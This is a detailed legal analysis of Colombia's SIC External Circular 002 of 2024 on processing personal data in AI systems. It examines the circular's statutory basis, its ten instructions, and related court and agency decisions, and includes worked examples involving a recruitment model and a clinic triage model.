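# Colombia's SIC External Circular 002 of 2024 on personal data in AI systems

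## What the circular is and the law it rests on

External Circular 002 of 2024 is a set of ten instructions from Colombia's data protection authority, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), on the use of personal data in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The SIC is an executive agency that also enforces consumer and competition law. An external circular is a general document in which a Colombian agency gives instructions to those it supervises. Colombia had no general AI law when the SIC issued this one, so the SIC relied on the data protection statutes already in force. It uses roughly the first half of the eight-page document to explain why those statutes apply to AI.

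Superintendent Cielo Rusinque signed the original circular, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Lineamientos sobre el Tratamiento de Datos personales en Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), dated 21 August 2024. The official gazette published it the next day in Diario Oficial 52.856, according to the transcription circulated as the Superintendencia's *Circular 2 de 2024* (2024).

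Rusinque addressed the circular to everyone the SIC supervises as data protection authority, a much larger group than AI companies. The SIC calls them "data administrators", a term that covers anyone who decides how to use personal data, anyone who handles the data on another's behalf, and the firms that supply, run and consult credit databases. The circular is therefore addressed to a shop that buys a ready-made recommendation system as well as to the company that built it. The SIC says the circular is meant to give data administrators certainty about processing personal data to develop, deploy or use AI, and to give security to the people whose data they use. It adds that AI systems typically make decisions on their own or help a person decide by offering predictions and recommendations.

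### Habeas data and the agency that enforces it

Article 15 of Colombia's Constitution establishes habeas data, the right to know, update and correct information that others hold about oneself. The SIC, an agency in the executive branch, enforces this right. The President sets the agency's structure and functions by decree, as in *Decreto 4886 de 2011* (Ministerio de Comercio, Industria y Turismo, 2011) and its amendment, *Decreto 092 de 2022* (Presidencia de la República, 2022).

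Congress put the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC) in charge of protecting personal data in 2012 and required it to work through a special office under a deputy superintendent for data protection. The 2022 decree placed a Habeas Data Directorate inside that office, according to an internal SIC staffing document. Colombia therefore has no separate privacy commission for this work, and the official who signed the AI circular also heads the country's competition and consumer authority.

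### The two statutes

The SIC relies on Law 1266 of 2008, which governs credit and commercial data, and Law 1581 of 2012, which sets the general rules on personal data. Both are statutory laws (leyes estatutarias), a class that the Constitution reserves for fundamental rights and a few other important matters. Congress must pass such a bill by absolute majority within one legislative session, and the Constitutional Court must review it before the President can sign. In *Sentencia C-748 de 2011* (2011), the Court struck out three articles of the bill that became Law 1581 because of the way Congress had inserted them. An agency cannot amend a statutory law by circular, and the SIC describes its instructions as harmonizing existing rules.

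Law 1266 covers financial, credit, commercial and services information. Its roles are modeled on credit reporting, in which a source supplies the data, an operator runs the database and a user consults it. The SIC shares supervision with the financial regulator, the Superintendencia Financiera. The law divides data into public, semiprivate and private, with credit records as the standard example of semiprivate data. Its definition of "personal data" also includes information about companies, unlike the definition in Law 1581.

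The Congreso de la República's *Ley Estatutaria 1581 de 2012* (2012) sets the general regime for personal data and defines three main roles. The data subject (titular) is the natural person the data are about. The controller (responsable) decides on the database or the processing, and the processor (encargado) processes the data on the controller's behalf. An organization that acts as both controller and processor has the duties of both. "Processing" means any operation on personal data, such as collection, storage, use, circulation or deletion.

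Article 4 contains eight principles. They matter here because the SIC presents several of its ten instructions as applications of them to AI.

| Article 4 | Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Legality | Processing must follow the law and the rules that develop it. |
| (b) | Purpose | Processing must serve a legitimate purpose, and the data subject must know what it is. |
| (c) | Freedom | Processing needs the data subject's prior, express and informed consent, unless a law or a court order dispenses with it. |
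| (d) | Truth or quality | Data must be truthful, complete, accurate, current, verifiable and comprehensible. The law prohibits processing partial or misleading data. |
| (e) | Transparency | Data subjects can find out, at any time and without restriction, whether a controller or processor holds data about them. |
| (f) | Restricted access and circulation | Only people whom the data subject or the law authorizes may process the data. Nonpublic data may not be online unless someone can technically control who sees them. |
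| (g) | Security | Controllers and processors must take technical, human and administrative measures against alteration, loss and unauthorized access or use. |
| (h) | Confidentiality | Everyone who handles nonpublic data must keep them confidential, even after their part in the work ends. |

The law applies to personal data in any database, public or private, but Congress exempted purely domestic files, databases for national security and defense, those for controlling money laundering and terrorist financing, intelligence files, journalistic archives, the census, and the credit databases that Law 1266 governs. The same article still applies the data protection principles to the exempted databases, within certain limits, so they are not wholly outside the law.

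Article 2 of the law covers processing in Colombian territory. It covers a controller or processor established elsewhere only where Colombian legislation applies to it under international rules and treaties. It has no test based on whether a foreign company serves people in Colombia. The SIC ends its circular with a broader statement that whoever creates, designs or uses "technological innovations" must follow all the rules for personal data collected or processed in Colombia. The two are partly compatible, because the statute counts collection as processing, so a foreign developer that gathers data in Colombia is processing them there. It is less clear where collection happens when a server in another country copies a Colombian's web page, which is how a good deal of AI training data is gathered, and the SIC does not address this in the circular.

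### From neutral statutes to AI

The SIC argues that AI needs large volumes of data to work and that "most of the time" these are personal data, so AI's effect on habeas data is "evident". "Most of the time" is probably too strong for AI in general, since a weather model, for example, needs no personal data. But this doesn't affect the legal argument, because the statutes apply only where there are personal data. When it describes AI as both scientific and social, the SIC cites an article by Grenfieth Sierra Cadena about AI in Colombia's high courts. The circular also lists a Grenfieth Sierra among the officials who drafted, reviewed and approved it.

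The circular gives two definitions of AI. CONPES 3975, a national policy document from 2019, describes AI as a field of computing that works on problems people associate with human intelligence. Because this defines a discipline, it does little to help a company decide whether its software counts as AI. The 2023 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is more useful for that. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from the input it receives how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. AI systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

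The definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover credit-scoring models, face recognition systems and chatbots. Its exact limits matter less than they would in a law that regulates AI itself. If a company shows that its software is ordinary statistics and not an AI system, it doesn't have to follow the circular's AI instructions, but Laws 1266 and 1581 still apply to every record it processes.

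The SIC's central argument is that both statutes are "thematically and technologically" neutral. It concludes that they apply to all processing by data administrators, whatever the method. It says this includes collecting or otherwise processing personal data to develop, test and monitor AI systems, or as part of deploying them. The SIC adds that Colombian law permits the use of technology to process data but also requires respect for the legal order.

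The SIC seems clearly right that the law is technologically neutral. Law 1581 defines processing as any operation, without mentioning tools, so it would be odd to exclude machine learning. The SIC's explicit mention of development and testing also matters, because a company might otherwise assume that its duties begin only when it releases a product to customers. The claim that the law is "thematically" neutral is harder to defend, because Law 1266 deals almost entirely with credit and commercial information and Law 1581 has a list of exceptions.

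Law 1581 applies to personal data recorded in a database, which it defines as an organized set of such data. A training set containing names and photographs clearly fits that definition. A trained model may reproduce some of those data without storing them as records. The SIC does not address whether such a model is also a database, and the law's technological neutrality does not settle the question.

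After discussing neutrality, the SIC covers demonstrated accountability, which is the duty to be able to prove to the SIC that effective compliance measures are in place. It treats privacy by design as one way of meeting that duty. It then discusses its own authority.

### The powers the SIC cites

The first source is article 21 of Law 1581. Paragraph (a) makes the SIC responsible for compliance with data protection legislation. Paragraph (e) is more useful for a circular because it empowers the SIC to give instructions on the measures and procedures controllers and processors need to bring their operations into line with the law. The SIC does not cite paragraph (i), which allows it to recommend changes to the rules as technology evolves. Citing (e) but not (i) fits the rest of the SIC's argument, because if the statutes already cover AI, the SIC can issue instructions on applying them without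 waiting for Congress.

The second source is number 55 of article 1 of Decree 4886 of 2011, which sets the SIC's structure. In its 2022 version, number 55 gives the SIC power to issue instructions on the administration of personal data, set criteria that make compliance easier and lay down procedures for applying the rules in full. The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Concepto 22421626* (2022), a legal opinion for a member of the public, sets out the SIC's data protection functions from the list in article 1, beginning at number 54. The list was still in force in 2026, when FEDe Colombia, a rule-of-law foundation, asked a court to annul number 56, on inspection visits and the gathering of evidence. Its *Acción de nulidad* (2026) does not challenge the power to issue instructions.

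The last two legal sources are Constitutional Court rulings. In C-1011 of 2008, which reviewed the bill that became Law 1266, the Court said that supervising credit data includes issuing instructions and orders on how to comply with the statute. The decree's wording is very close to the Court's, including on criteria and procedures. In C-748 of 2011, the Court found that the functions in article 21 matched international standards for a data protection authority. It also classed them as "administrative police" functions, which in Colombian law means regulatory supervision by technical bodies of the executive. Because C-1011 concerns credit data, C-748 and article 21(e) matter more for AI systems in general.

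This part of the signed original contains two citation errors, neither of which affects the argument. The SIC once writes "Law 1582 of 2012" instead of Law 1581, and it places the security principle in article 5(g) of that law instead of article 4(g). Article 5 defines sensitive data and has no paragraph (g), and a later footnote in the circular cites article 4(g) correctly. The gazette transcription introduces its own error by changing that footnote's citation to article 4(a).

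### Ruling T-323 and the judge who used ChatGPT

The last authority the circular cites before its instructions is a Constitutional Court decision of 2 August 2024, issued nineteen days before the circular. The case concerned a boy with autism whose mother wanted his health insurer to waive his fees and pay for his transport to treatment. She had brought a tutela, a fast constitutional action to protect fundamental rights, and won. The appeal judge upheld the decision in January 2023 and then announced that he would use generative AI to extend his arguments. He put four questions to ChatGPT 3.5, including whether an autistic minor is exempt from therapy fees and whether judges should grant tutelas in such cases, and copied the answers into his judgment.

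In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the Corte Constitucional asked whether a judge or a machine had decided the case. In March 2024, its staff put questions to ChatGPT themselves to compare the results. The Court found no violation of due process, essentially because the judge had reached and reasoned his decision before he consulted the tool. It faulted him on transparency and responsibility but not on privacy, since he had entered no personal data about the boy or anyone else in the dispute. The Court gave the judiciary twelve principles for using AI, including human control and privacy, and ordered its governing council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, to publish guidelines within four months. It also ordered the council to send the ruling to every court in the country, which the council did in October with *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

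The SIC uses almost none of this, though it quotes a short passage from paragraph 143. There, the Court observes that Congress drafted Laws 1266 and 1581 neutrally, so they apply to processing with any manual or technological tool, and any AI system must therefore comply with them. Two paragraphs later, the Court adds that AI uses involving data protection must follow the principles in article 4 of each law.

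This passage gives the SIC's reading some support, but not much. It comes from a background survey of AI in Colombia. The case was about due process and health care, and the judge had entered no personal data, so deciding it did not require settling how data protection law applies to ChatGPT. The text of the statutes is stronger support, and the SIC could have made its case without the ruling.

The Constitutional Court also wrote that Colombia had no binding, specialized legal framework for AI and that several bills were pending. One of them, a statutory bill in the House of Representatives, would have changed parts of Law 1581 on the SIC's functions, provided for audits of algorithms and given the SIC power to punish breaches of the new AI rules. Until Congress passed a law, the Court expected people to rely on self-regulation and voluntary restraint in deciding how to use AI properly.

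In *Novedades en lineamientos de IA y el tratamiento de datos* (2024), the law firm Cuatrecasas treated the ruling and the circular as two responses to the same lack of legislation. According to the firm, the ruling bars court staff from entering semiprivate, private or confidential case data into an AI tool that a private party owns. The Court therefore did not rely on self-regulation alone. Existing law already applied where personal data were involved, and the SIC issued its instructions in that area.

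## When personal data may be used in an AI system

Four of the SIC's ten instructions govern whether an organization may use personal data in an AI system. Instruction I is a balancing test, II is a precautionary rule for uncertain harm, V concerns data quality, and IX concerns data from the internet. An organization that needs authorization, meaning the data subject's prior, express and informed consent, may not use the data without it, even if it meets the other requirements, including the balancing test and the precautionary rule.

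### The four-part test

In instruction I, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio requires anyone processing personal data in AI to weigh the processing against four criteria:

- Suitability (idoneidad): the processing is capable of achieving the proposed objective.
- Necessity (necesidad): no other measure is both more moderate in its impact on data protection and equally effective for achieving that objective.
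- Reasonableness (razonabilidad): the processing must aim to fulfill constitutional purposes.
- Strict proportionality (proporcionalidad en sentido estricto): the disadvantages of affecting habeas data must not outweigh the advantages gained by restricting the right to data protection.

German courts developed this kind of test to decide when the state may limit a fundamental right, and Colombia's Constitutional Court has used versions of it since the 1990s to review laws and official measures. Courts normally ask first whether the state has a legitimate aim, and then whether the measure is suitable, necessary and proportionate. The SIC's reasonableness criterion roughly matches the question about the aim, but comes third. The SIC cites no ruling or statute for the test, and Law 1581 does not contain it.

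The SIC also has companies apply the test instead of courts. A court is independent of the legislature whose law it reviews, but a company following instruction I weighs its own advantages against other people's rights. The SIC does not say whether the company's profit counts as an advantage or only public benefits do. If the two sides balance exactly, the processing passes the test.

A shop that uses personal data to sell more shoes probably meets the reasonableness requirement, even though it is not obviously pursuing a constitutional purpose. Article 333 of the Constitution protects free economic activity within the limits of the common good, and article 4(b) of Law 1581 requires only a purpose that is legitimate under the Constitution and the law. If every purpose had to advance a constitutional goal, a lot of ordinary commerce would be unlawful, and nothing in the circular suggests that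 the SIC wants that.

### Why the test does not replace authorization

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a "legitimate interests" ground, which lets a company process personal data without consent when the processing is necessary for its legitimate interests, unless the person's own interests or rights override them. AI developers in Europe have relied on this ground to train models. Because it requires a balancing exercise much like the one in instruction I, a reader who knows European law could easily mistake instruction I for the Colombian version.

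It isn't. Under article 9 of Law 1581, a controller needs the data subject's prior and informed authorization, in a form that someone can check later, unless the law makes an exception. In article 10, the Congreso de la República listed five:

- information that a public body requires for its legal functions, or that a court orders
- data of a public nature
- medical or health emergencies
- processing that the law authorizes for historical, statistical or scientific purposes
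- data from the civil registry

None of these depends on a balance of interests. The closest wording is in article 6, on sensitive data (such as health, ethnic origin, political views, union membership and biometrics). It lets nonprofit bodies with political, philosophical, religious or union aims process data about their members and regular contacts in the course of their "legitimate activities", so a company cannot rely on it.

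The SIC can't add a sixth exception to the authorization requirement by circular, and instruction IX repeats that requirement. The four-part test is therefore an extra condition on processing that already has authorization or falls under an exception. It applies in both cases because article 10 requires anyone who uses an exception to follow the rest of the law.

The fourth exception covers processing that the law authorizes for statistical purposes. A developer who argued that training a model is statistics would still have to cite a law authorizing that processing, and Colombia has no general one for AI training.

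*Decreto 1377 de 2013* (Presidente de la República de Colombia, 2013) requires a controller to ask for authorization no later than when it collects the data, and to tell the person which data it will collect and every specific purpose. People can agree in writing, orally or through conduct that unequivocally shows agreement, but silence never counts. If the purpose changes, the controller needs a new authorization. For example, a delivery company that holds addresses to deliver parcels would need a new authorization before using them to train a model that predicts its customers' incomes.

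The decree once allowed something close to an opt-out for data that controllers already held when it came into force. Controllers that could not contact everyone, or could do so only at disproportionate cost, could publish a notice in a newspaper or on a website. They could then keep using the data of anyone who had not asked for deletion within thirty business days, for the same or compatible purposes. They had a month to set this up. An AI developer has as much trouble contacting the millions of people in a training set, but it cannot use this option for data it collects today.

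### How much data minimization the rules contain

The term "data minimization" does not appear in the circular or in Law 1581, although summaries often list it as a duty under the circular. In the GDPR, it means using only data that are adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose.

Existing law already imposes much of the duty. The purpose principle in article 4(b) lets the SIC assess the data against a stated purpose, but it doesn't limit the quantity. Article 4 of Decree 1377 does, by restricting collection to data that are pertinent and adequate for the purpose. The SIC can also require a controller to explain why it needed to collect the data in each case. Once the data have served their purpose, the controller must delete them, unless it has a legal or contractual duty to keep them.

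The necessity criterion covers every operation on the data, including training. If a company could train an equally good model with fewer fields, with data on fewer people or without names, it has to do so.

The necessity test is weak because it rules out a use of personal data only if a less intrusive alternative would be "equally effective". More data usually makes a model at least slightly better, so a developer can nearly always pass this test by saying that a smaller dataset would not have worked as well. The developer must still pass the strict proportionality test, under which a tiny gain in accuracy may not justify adding a million people's records, but the SIC gives no measure for deciding whether a gain is large enough.

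A bill to amend Law 1581 reached the House of Representatives in 2025. The *Informe de ponencia para segundo debate del Proyecto de Ley Estatutaria* (2025), published in the Gaceta del Congreso, lists data minimization among the principles that the GDPR helped spread to other countries. The bill's rapporteurs also wrote that the current law does not address AI or automated decisions, although they thought its technological neutrality was mostly adequate. The bill seems to have lapsed. Statutory bills cannot carry over to a new legislative session, and Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC, Edición No. 16* (2026) does not list it among the technology bills that continued after July 2026.

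### Uncertain harm

Instruction II applies when it is uncertain what harm processing could cause. To avoid grave and irreversible harm, the data administrator must either abstain from the processing or take precautionary or preventive measures that protect the data subject's rights and dignity and other human rights.

This is a version of the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against a serious threat. The 1992 Rio Declaration refers to "serious or irreversible damage". The SIC writes "grave and irreversible", so on a literal reading the possible harm must be both, and serious but reversible harm would not trigger the rule.

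Law 1581 has no equivalent to Instruction II, and the SIC gives no source for the rule. The closest provision in the statute is the security principle, which the SIC has called "eminently preventive" because controllers must protect data before anyone suffers harm. But that principle covers loss, tampering and unauthorized access or use. Instruction II goes further than the statute because it also covers harm from a system that works as its maker intended.

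The rule is milder in practice than it sounds, because the data administrator can choose between abstaining and taking measures, and the SIC does not say which measures are enough or how much uncertainty triggers the duty. Almost every AI system involves some uncertainty, so whether the rule applies depends mostly on whether the potential harm is "grave and irreversible". A film recommender that uses viewing histories probably falls outside the rule. A face recognition system is more likely to be covered, because people can't change their faces if their facial data leak.

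### Partial and outdated training data

Instruction V applies the quality principle in article 4(d) of Law 1581 to AI almost word for word, including the requirement that data be complete, accurate and current and the ban on partial or fragmented data.

Taken literally, this would prohibit most AI training on personal data. A training set is nearly always a sample, so it is partial. It is also a copy made at one point in time, so it immediately starts to go out of date. Developers of language models also cut documents into short pieces before training, which fragments the data.

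The SIC can't mean this literally, because in the next instruction it recommends differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the output of an analysis. In the local version that the SIC describes, each person deliberately makes their own data inaccurate by adding noise, so that nobody knows the true value.

A more workable reading is that data must be good enough, as information about a person, for how they are used. An earlier case gives this some support. Dataset Tecnologies ran a website, datajuridica.com, that sold searches of court records, and some of the results in complaints to the SIC were untrue or out of date. In 2022 the SIC penalized the company and ordered it, among other things, to give users current, truthful and complete information that did not mislead them about its date. The company appealed, and in the Superintendencia de Industria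 y Comercio's *Resolución Número 58834 de 2023* (2023), the acting deputy superintendent for data protection upheld the penalty but revised the instructions. He explained the quality principle mainly as a duty not to circulate false data that could mislead the people who consult them.

On this reading, a developer may train a model on job titles from 2022 to learn how careers usually develop, but may not tell an employer in 2026 that a named person still holds their 2022 job. The reading also removes an apparent conflict with minimization, because "complete" then means complete for the purpose. However, it is an inference, and the SIC repeated the statutory prohibition without qualifying it.

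### Data from the internet

In instruction IX, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio distinguishes information that is "accessible to the public" from information "of a public nature". Anyone who collects private, semiprivate or sensitive data online still needs the data subject's authorization to use them.

Decree 1377 defines public data as data that are not semiprivate, private or sensitive. Examples include a person's civil status, profession or trade, and status as a merchant or public servant. Such data can appear in public registers, public documents, official gazettes and final court judgments that are not confidential. Article 5 allows anyone to process data from a publicly accessible source, but only if the data are public by nature. A diagnosis is therefore still sensitive when it appears on an open web page. Because the decree defines public data mostly by exclusion and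 its list of examples is open, many ordinary facts are hard to classify, such as where someone worked ten years ago.

The SIC supports instruction IX with its orders to LinkedIn of 15 November 2023, *Resolución Número 71406 de 2023* (Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio, 2023). In April 2021, the news site Cybernews reported that scraping, the automated copying of information from websites, had exposed data on about 500 million LinkedIn users. That August, the SIC asked LinkedIn whether the exposed accounts included Colombians' data. LinkedIn replied in February 2022 that it had no breakdown by country. In August 2022, the SIC asked for the exact number of Colombian accounts and whether LinkedIn regarded scraping as unauthorized access. It had no answer on file when it issued the orders fifteen months later. The SIC put LinkedIn's active users in Colombia at 12 million in January 2023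 (Superindustria, 2023).

The SIC ordered LinkedIn to strengthen its security, adopt a written security program and test it periodically, report incidents promptly, train its staff and monitor whether its measures worked. LinkedIn also had to commission an independent audit within four months of the orders becoming final, and another every year for five years. The SIC described the orders as preventive measures, not a sanction, and LinkedIn could appeal.

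The resolution is odd support for a rule about people who collect data, because all its orders concern LinkedIn, the company whose pages others had copied. The sentences that the SIC reuses in the circular come from the resolution's reasoning, and the SIC did not have to decide whether any scraper had broken the law.

The SIC held that Law 1581 applies to LinkedIn because the company collects data in Colombia by placing cookies on devices there. This reasoning does not cover a foreign developer that only copies web pages. Foreign companies have disputed the SIC's view of its jurisdiction, including in court, according to the Gaceta del Congreso.

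The Dataset decision, issued seven weeks earlier, is much better authority, though the circular does not cite it. In that case, the company did the scraping, taking records from the judiciary's search pages. It argued that the judiciary publishes them for anyone to consult. The SIC answered that the results included private, semiprivate and even sensitive data, so the company needed authorization. To process data without authorization, a company must make sure that all of it is public by nature. The SIC suspended the site's data processing for up to six months.

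Dataset had also told the SIC that it stored no results, because it searched the court pages again for each query. The SIC replied that collecting data counts as processing, with or without a database. It would probably say the same to a developer that trains a model on web pages and then deletes its copies.

### A recruitment company

Suppose a recruitment company in Bogotá copies 200,000 open profiles from a professional network and uses them to train a model that ranks job candidates. Each profile includes a name, photograph, job title, work history, education and some posts. The company has not asked anyone for authorization.

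Instruction IX is the first problem. The company can use job titles, because the decree lists profession or trade as public data. Whether work history and education also count as public is arguable. Photographs and posts may reveal ethnic origin, religion or union membership. Law 1581 prohibits processing such data without explicit authorization, and its few exceptions don't apply here.

The company can't use the profiles as they stand to train a ranking model, because a controller has to tell people its specific purposes and nobody told these people about that one. Passing the four-part test wouldn't change this. People do publish these profiles so that recruiters will find them, and someone who writes in a profile that they want offers may well have authorized recruiters to contact them, but that authorization doesn't cover training a model.

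Suppose it starts again with 5,000 volunteers who authorize the training. Instruction I now matters more:

- On suitability, the company needs some evidence that the model can pick out good candidates, and a model that has only learned whom past employers liked may not do that.
- On necessity, it should drop names, photographs and posts if the model ranks equally well without them.
- On reasonableness, filling jobs is a legitimate purpose and should pass easily.
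- On strict proportionality, the company has to set the recruiters' saved hours against the risk of unfair rejections. It has a good case if a recruiter still reads the applications that the model ranks low, and a much weaker one if the software rejects them automatically.

Instruction II may apply because the company can't be sure whether the model will mark down, for example, women who return to work after a long break. Missing one job is usually not irreversible, but if many employers buy the same ranking, the same people could lose out for years, which is closer to what the SIC describes. A careful company could continue the project, but it would assume that the rule applies, compare the model's results across such groups before selling it, and record the risk in its privacy impact study.

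Instruction V affects training and ranking differently. People exaggerate on their profiles and forget to update them. These errors are probably tolerable when a system learns general patterns from thousands of careers, but they are not tolerable when it ranks a particular candidate, so the company should ask that person for a current CV.

The company faces another obstacle, which the SIC quoted in the Dataset decision but left out of the circular. In C-748 of 2011, the Constitutional Court read article 4(f) of Law 1581 as prohibiting the cross-matching of different databases without express legal authorization. It also concluded that nobody may cause a person adverse legal effects based solely on information in a database. A recruiter that merges profiles from three networks comes close to breaking the first prohibition. Rejecting someone on the model's score alone might break the second,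 although a lost chance at a job may not count as a legal effect.

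## What organizations must do, document and prove

An organization that has permission to use personal data in an AI system must also be able to prove to the SIC that it handles the data properly. Six of the circular's ten instructions cover these duties: risk management (III), the privacy impact study (IV), privacy by design (VI), transparency (VII), security (VIII) and data subjects' rights (X). The SIC bases much of this on demonstrated accountability, a duty that Congress did not include in Law 1581.

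### Where demonstrated accountability comes from

Jaramillo Londoño (2020), in *El Alcance del Principio de Responsabilidad Demostrada*, traced the duty to Decree 1377 of 2013. The government later moved it into the commerce sector's compiled rules, Decree 1074 of 2015, as article 2.2.2.25.6.1. Congress created the same duty for credit data by statute, when *Ley Estatutaria 2157 de 2021* (Congreso de Colombia, 2021) added article 19A to Law 1266. A clinic's duty still comes from the decree, which a President could amend.

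Under both articles, how much an organization must do depends on its legal nature and size, the kind of data, the type of processing and the potential risks to data subjects' rights. The SIC quotes both articles in the circular but ends each quotation just before this list. These factors still apply, because a circular can't override a decree or a statute. A corner shop therefore doesn't need the same compliance program as a bank, though someone who read only the circular might think it does. In footnote 7, the SIC says that mitigation should be proportional to the gravity of the possible harm, but it doesn't mention the organization's size.

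The decree places the general duty of accountability on controllers and requires others who process data to provide only evidence of their security measures. The circular extends that duty to all data administrators, including a processor such as a cloud company that trains a model for a client.

A written policy isn't enough proof. The SIC can ask why a controller needed the data and demand evidence that its security measures are in use. The rules are much less specific about what else would satisfy the SIC, and Jaramillo Londoño considered this a problem for companies. She reviewed all 99 first-instance data protection decisions on the SIC's website and found 23 that discussed the duty, in cases involving organizations as different as Uber, Bancolombia and a school.

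### The risk system

Instruction III requires data administrators to have a system for managing the risks of processing personal data in AI. The system must identify, measure, control and monitor whatever could affect how they manage those risks. This wording comes almost unchanged from the SIC's 2015 guide on accountability, but the 2024 circular presents it as something the SIC "requires". The guide was not binding, and according to Jaramillo Londoño, the SIC compared it to "soft law" in a 2016 decision about the health company Colmédica.

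A clinic might want to train a triage model, software that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need care. It would identify risks by listing what could go wrong, such as the model underrating heart attacks in women, and measure each risk by estimating how likely and how serious it is. It could control the risk by having a nurse check every ranking. After launch, it would monitor results, because changes in patients or equipment can stop the model from working well.

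Footnote 7 gives a non-exhaustive list of risks that organizations must consider. It covers risks in an algorithm's design as well as risks in its operation, which are human biases, technical failures, security vulnerabilities and faulty implementation. The list shows that the SIC expects more than protection against hackers.

The instruction is less clear about whose risk counts. Read literally, the sentence from the 2015 guide concerns the organization's own risk in complying with data protection law, whereas footnote 7 concerns harm from the processing. A clinic could rate its own legal risk as low while its patients face serious danger, so it should record the two separately.

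### The privacy impact study

Instruction IV requires an organization to carry out and document a privacy impact study before it designs and develops an AI system that is likely to pose a high risk to data subjects. Neither Law 1581 nor Decree 1377 mentions such a study. The SIC's best argument for requiring one is probably article 27 of the decree, which requires a controller's accountability measures to be consistent with the SIC's instructions.

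The three minimum contents closely resemble those in article 35(7) of the GDPR, but the SIC left out one of the European requirements entirely.

| GDPR, article 35(7) | Instruction IV |
|---|---|
| (a) A systematic description of the processing and its purposes, including any legitimate interest the controller relies on | (a) A detailed description of the processing operations, with no mention of purposes |
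| (b) An assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purposes | No equivalent |
| (c) An assessment of the risks to data subjects' rights and freedoms | (b) An assessment of the specific risks to those rights and freedoms, which must at least identify and classify them |
| (d) Measures to address the risks, protect the data and demonstrate compliance, taking account of data subjects and other people concerned | (c) Measures to prevent the risks and protect the data, including security and software design, taking account of data subjects and other people who might be affected |

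The lack of a necessity and proportionality assessment in the impact study matters less than it seems to, because the four-part test in instruction I already covers both. The SIC doesn't say that organizations must record the result of that test, but an organization that has to prove compliance would be unwise not to, and the impact study is the obvious place to do it.

The SIC doesn't define "high risk". The GDPR gives three examples, including large-scale processing of health data, and requires national authorities to publish lists of processing that needs an assessment. A Colombian company has to decide for itself whether the risk is high. If it decides that the risk is low, it should record why, since the SIC may ask for its reasons if something goes wrong.

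Organizations don't have to file the study with the SIC or publish it. The circular also has no equivalent to the European rule that controllers must consult their authority before processing if a high risk would remain despite their measures. It doesn't require organizations to update the study either, although instruction III's duty to monitor risks suggests they should.

The GDPR requires the impact assessment before processing starts, but the SIC wants it earlier, before design. Nobody can describe the operations in detail at that stage, so it makes sense to write a first version when someone proposes the project and revise it as the design develops.

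It's also unclear what a company should do if it buys a finished system, since it doesn't design anything. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2024) describes the study as necessary before an organization implements any activity that processes personal data with AI. This would cover buyers, but it leaves out the high-risk condition, which appears in both the circular and Cuatrecasas's summary. Read literally, the circular doesn't require a buyer to do the study, though the buyer still needs the risk system in instruction III.

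### A clinic's study

Suppose the clinic has records of 80,000 emergency visits. Health data are sensitive, so the clinic needs each patient's explicit authorization to train the model on them, unless an exception applies. Decree 1377 also prohibits making any activity conditional on someone providing sensitive data, so the clinic shouldn't turn away a patient who refuses to let it use their records for training. A wrong ranking could delay urgent care, so the project is high-risk by any reasonable definition.

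The clinic would explain in the description that it plans to copy age, sex, symptoms, vital signs, the nurse's original ranking and the final diagnosis from its records. It would say who will train the model, where the copies will be stored, who can open them and when the clinic will delete them. It would also describe live use, in which the model processes a new patient's data and suggests a ranking.

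The risk assessment and the measures could go in one table:

| Risk | Classification | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns from past nurses to underrate some patients' symptoms | Very serious, fairly likely | Train on final diagnoses as well as nurses' rankings, and compare missed emergencies by sex and age |
| Nurses trust the model over what they see | Very serious, fairly likely | The nurse ranks the patient before seeing the model's suggestion |
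| The software fails during a shift | Serious, likely at some point | Keep the existing triage procedure and practice using it |
| An employee or intruder reads the training records | Serious, less likely | Remove names and identity numbers, restrict access and log it |
| The model reveals that a past patient had a rare disease | Serious, unlikely | Limit each record's influence on the model and test it for leaks |

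These classifications are guesses, and the clinic should replace them with test results when it has them. It should also run the model for a few months without showing anyone its rankings, to see how often it would have been wrong. The instruction's reference to "other people" is also relevant, because if the model ranks one patient too high, another waits longer, even one whose records were never in the training data.

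### Privacy by design and by default

Privacy by design means building protection for personal data into a system from the start. Privacy by default means the system's initial settings protect that data, so people don't have to change them to avoid sharing it. In the circular, the SIC briefly explains privacy by design but doesn't explain privacy by default.

The SIC had worked on both before. In November 2020 it published for comment a plan for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies develop a project with advice from the regulator. The SIC's *Sandbox on privacy by design and by default in AI projects* (2021) was open to e-commerce, advertising or marketing projects that were still at the design stage and had not processed any personal data. Regional AI guidance also existed. The member authorities of the Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos, a network for Spain, Portugal and Latin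 America, had approved its *Orientaciones Específicas para el Cumplimiento de los Principios y Derechos* (2019) after a public consultation.

In the Spanish version of its sandbox document, *Sandbox sobre privacidad desde el diseño y por defecto* (2021), the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC) stated that privacy by design and by default was not part of Law 1581. It then quoted article 21(i), on recommending new rules, which it left out of the circular. In the circular, the SIC presented privacy by design as a way to meet the accountability duty and the security principle. Both positions can be right, since a measure can help a company comply with a law that never mentions it. But the SIC's earlier statement makes it hard to argue that Law 1581 requires privacy by design as such.

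The circular is also inconsistent about what it requires. In the preamble, the SIC says that anyone analyzing data to train an AI system "must" apply mathematical techniques that prevent identification of the person who provided the information. Instruction VI says only that differential privacy is one way to achieve privacy by design and by default through mathematical techniques.

A developer therefore doesn't have to use differential privacy. Whether it must use some other mathematical technique depends on how much weight the preamble has. The word "must" appears there, before the SIC's instructions begin, so by itself it is a weak basis for a penalty, and Cuatrecasas treats the use of mathematical techniques as a recommendation. The sentence would also be very hard to follow literally, since few techniques can guarantee that nobody will ever be identified. Removing names often fails because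 a birth date, a neighborhood and the date of a hospital visit may together identify one person.

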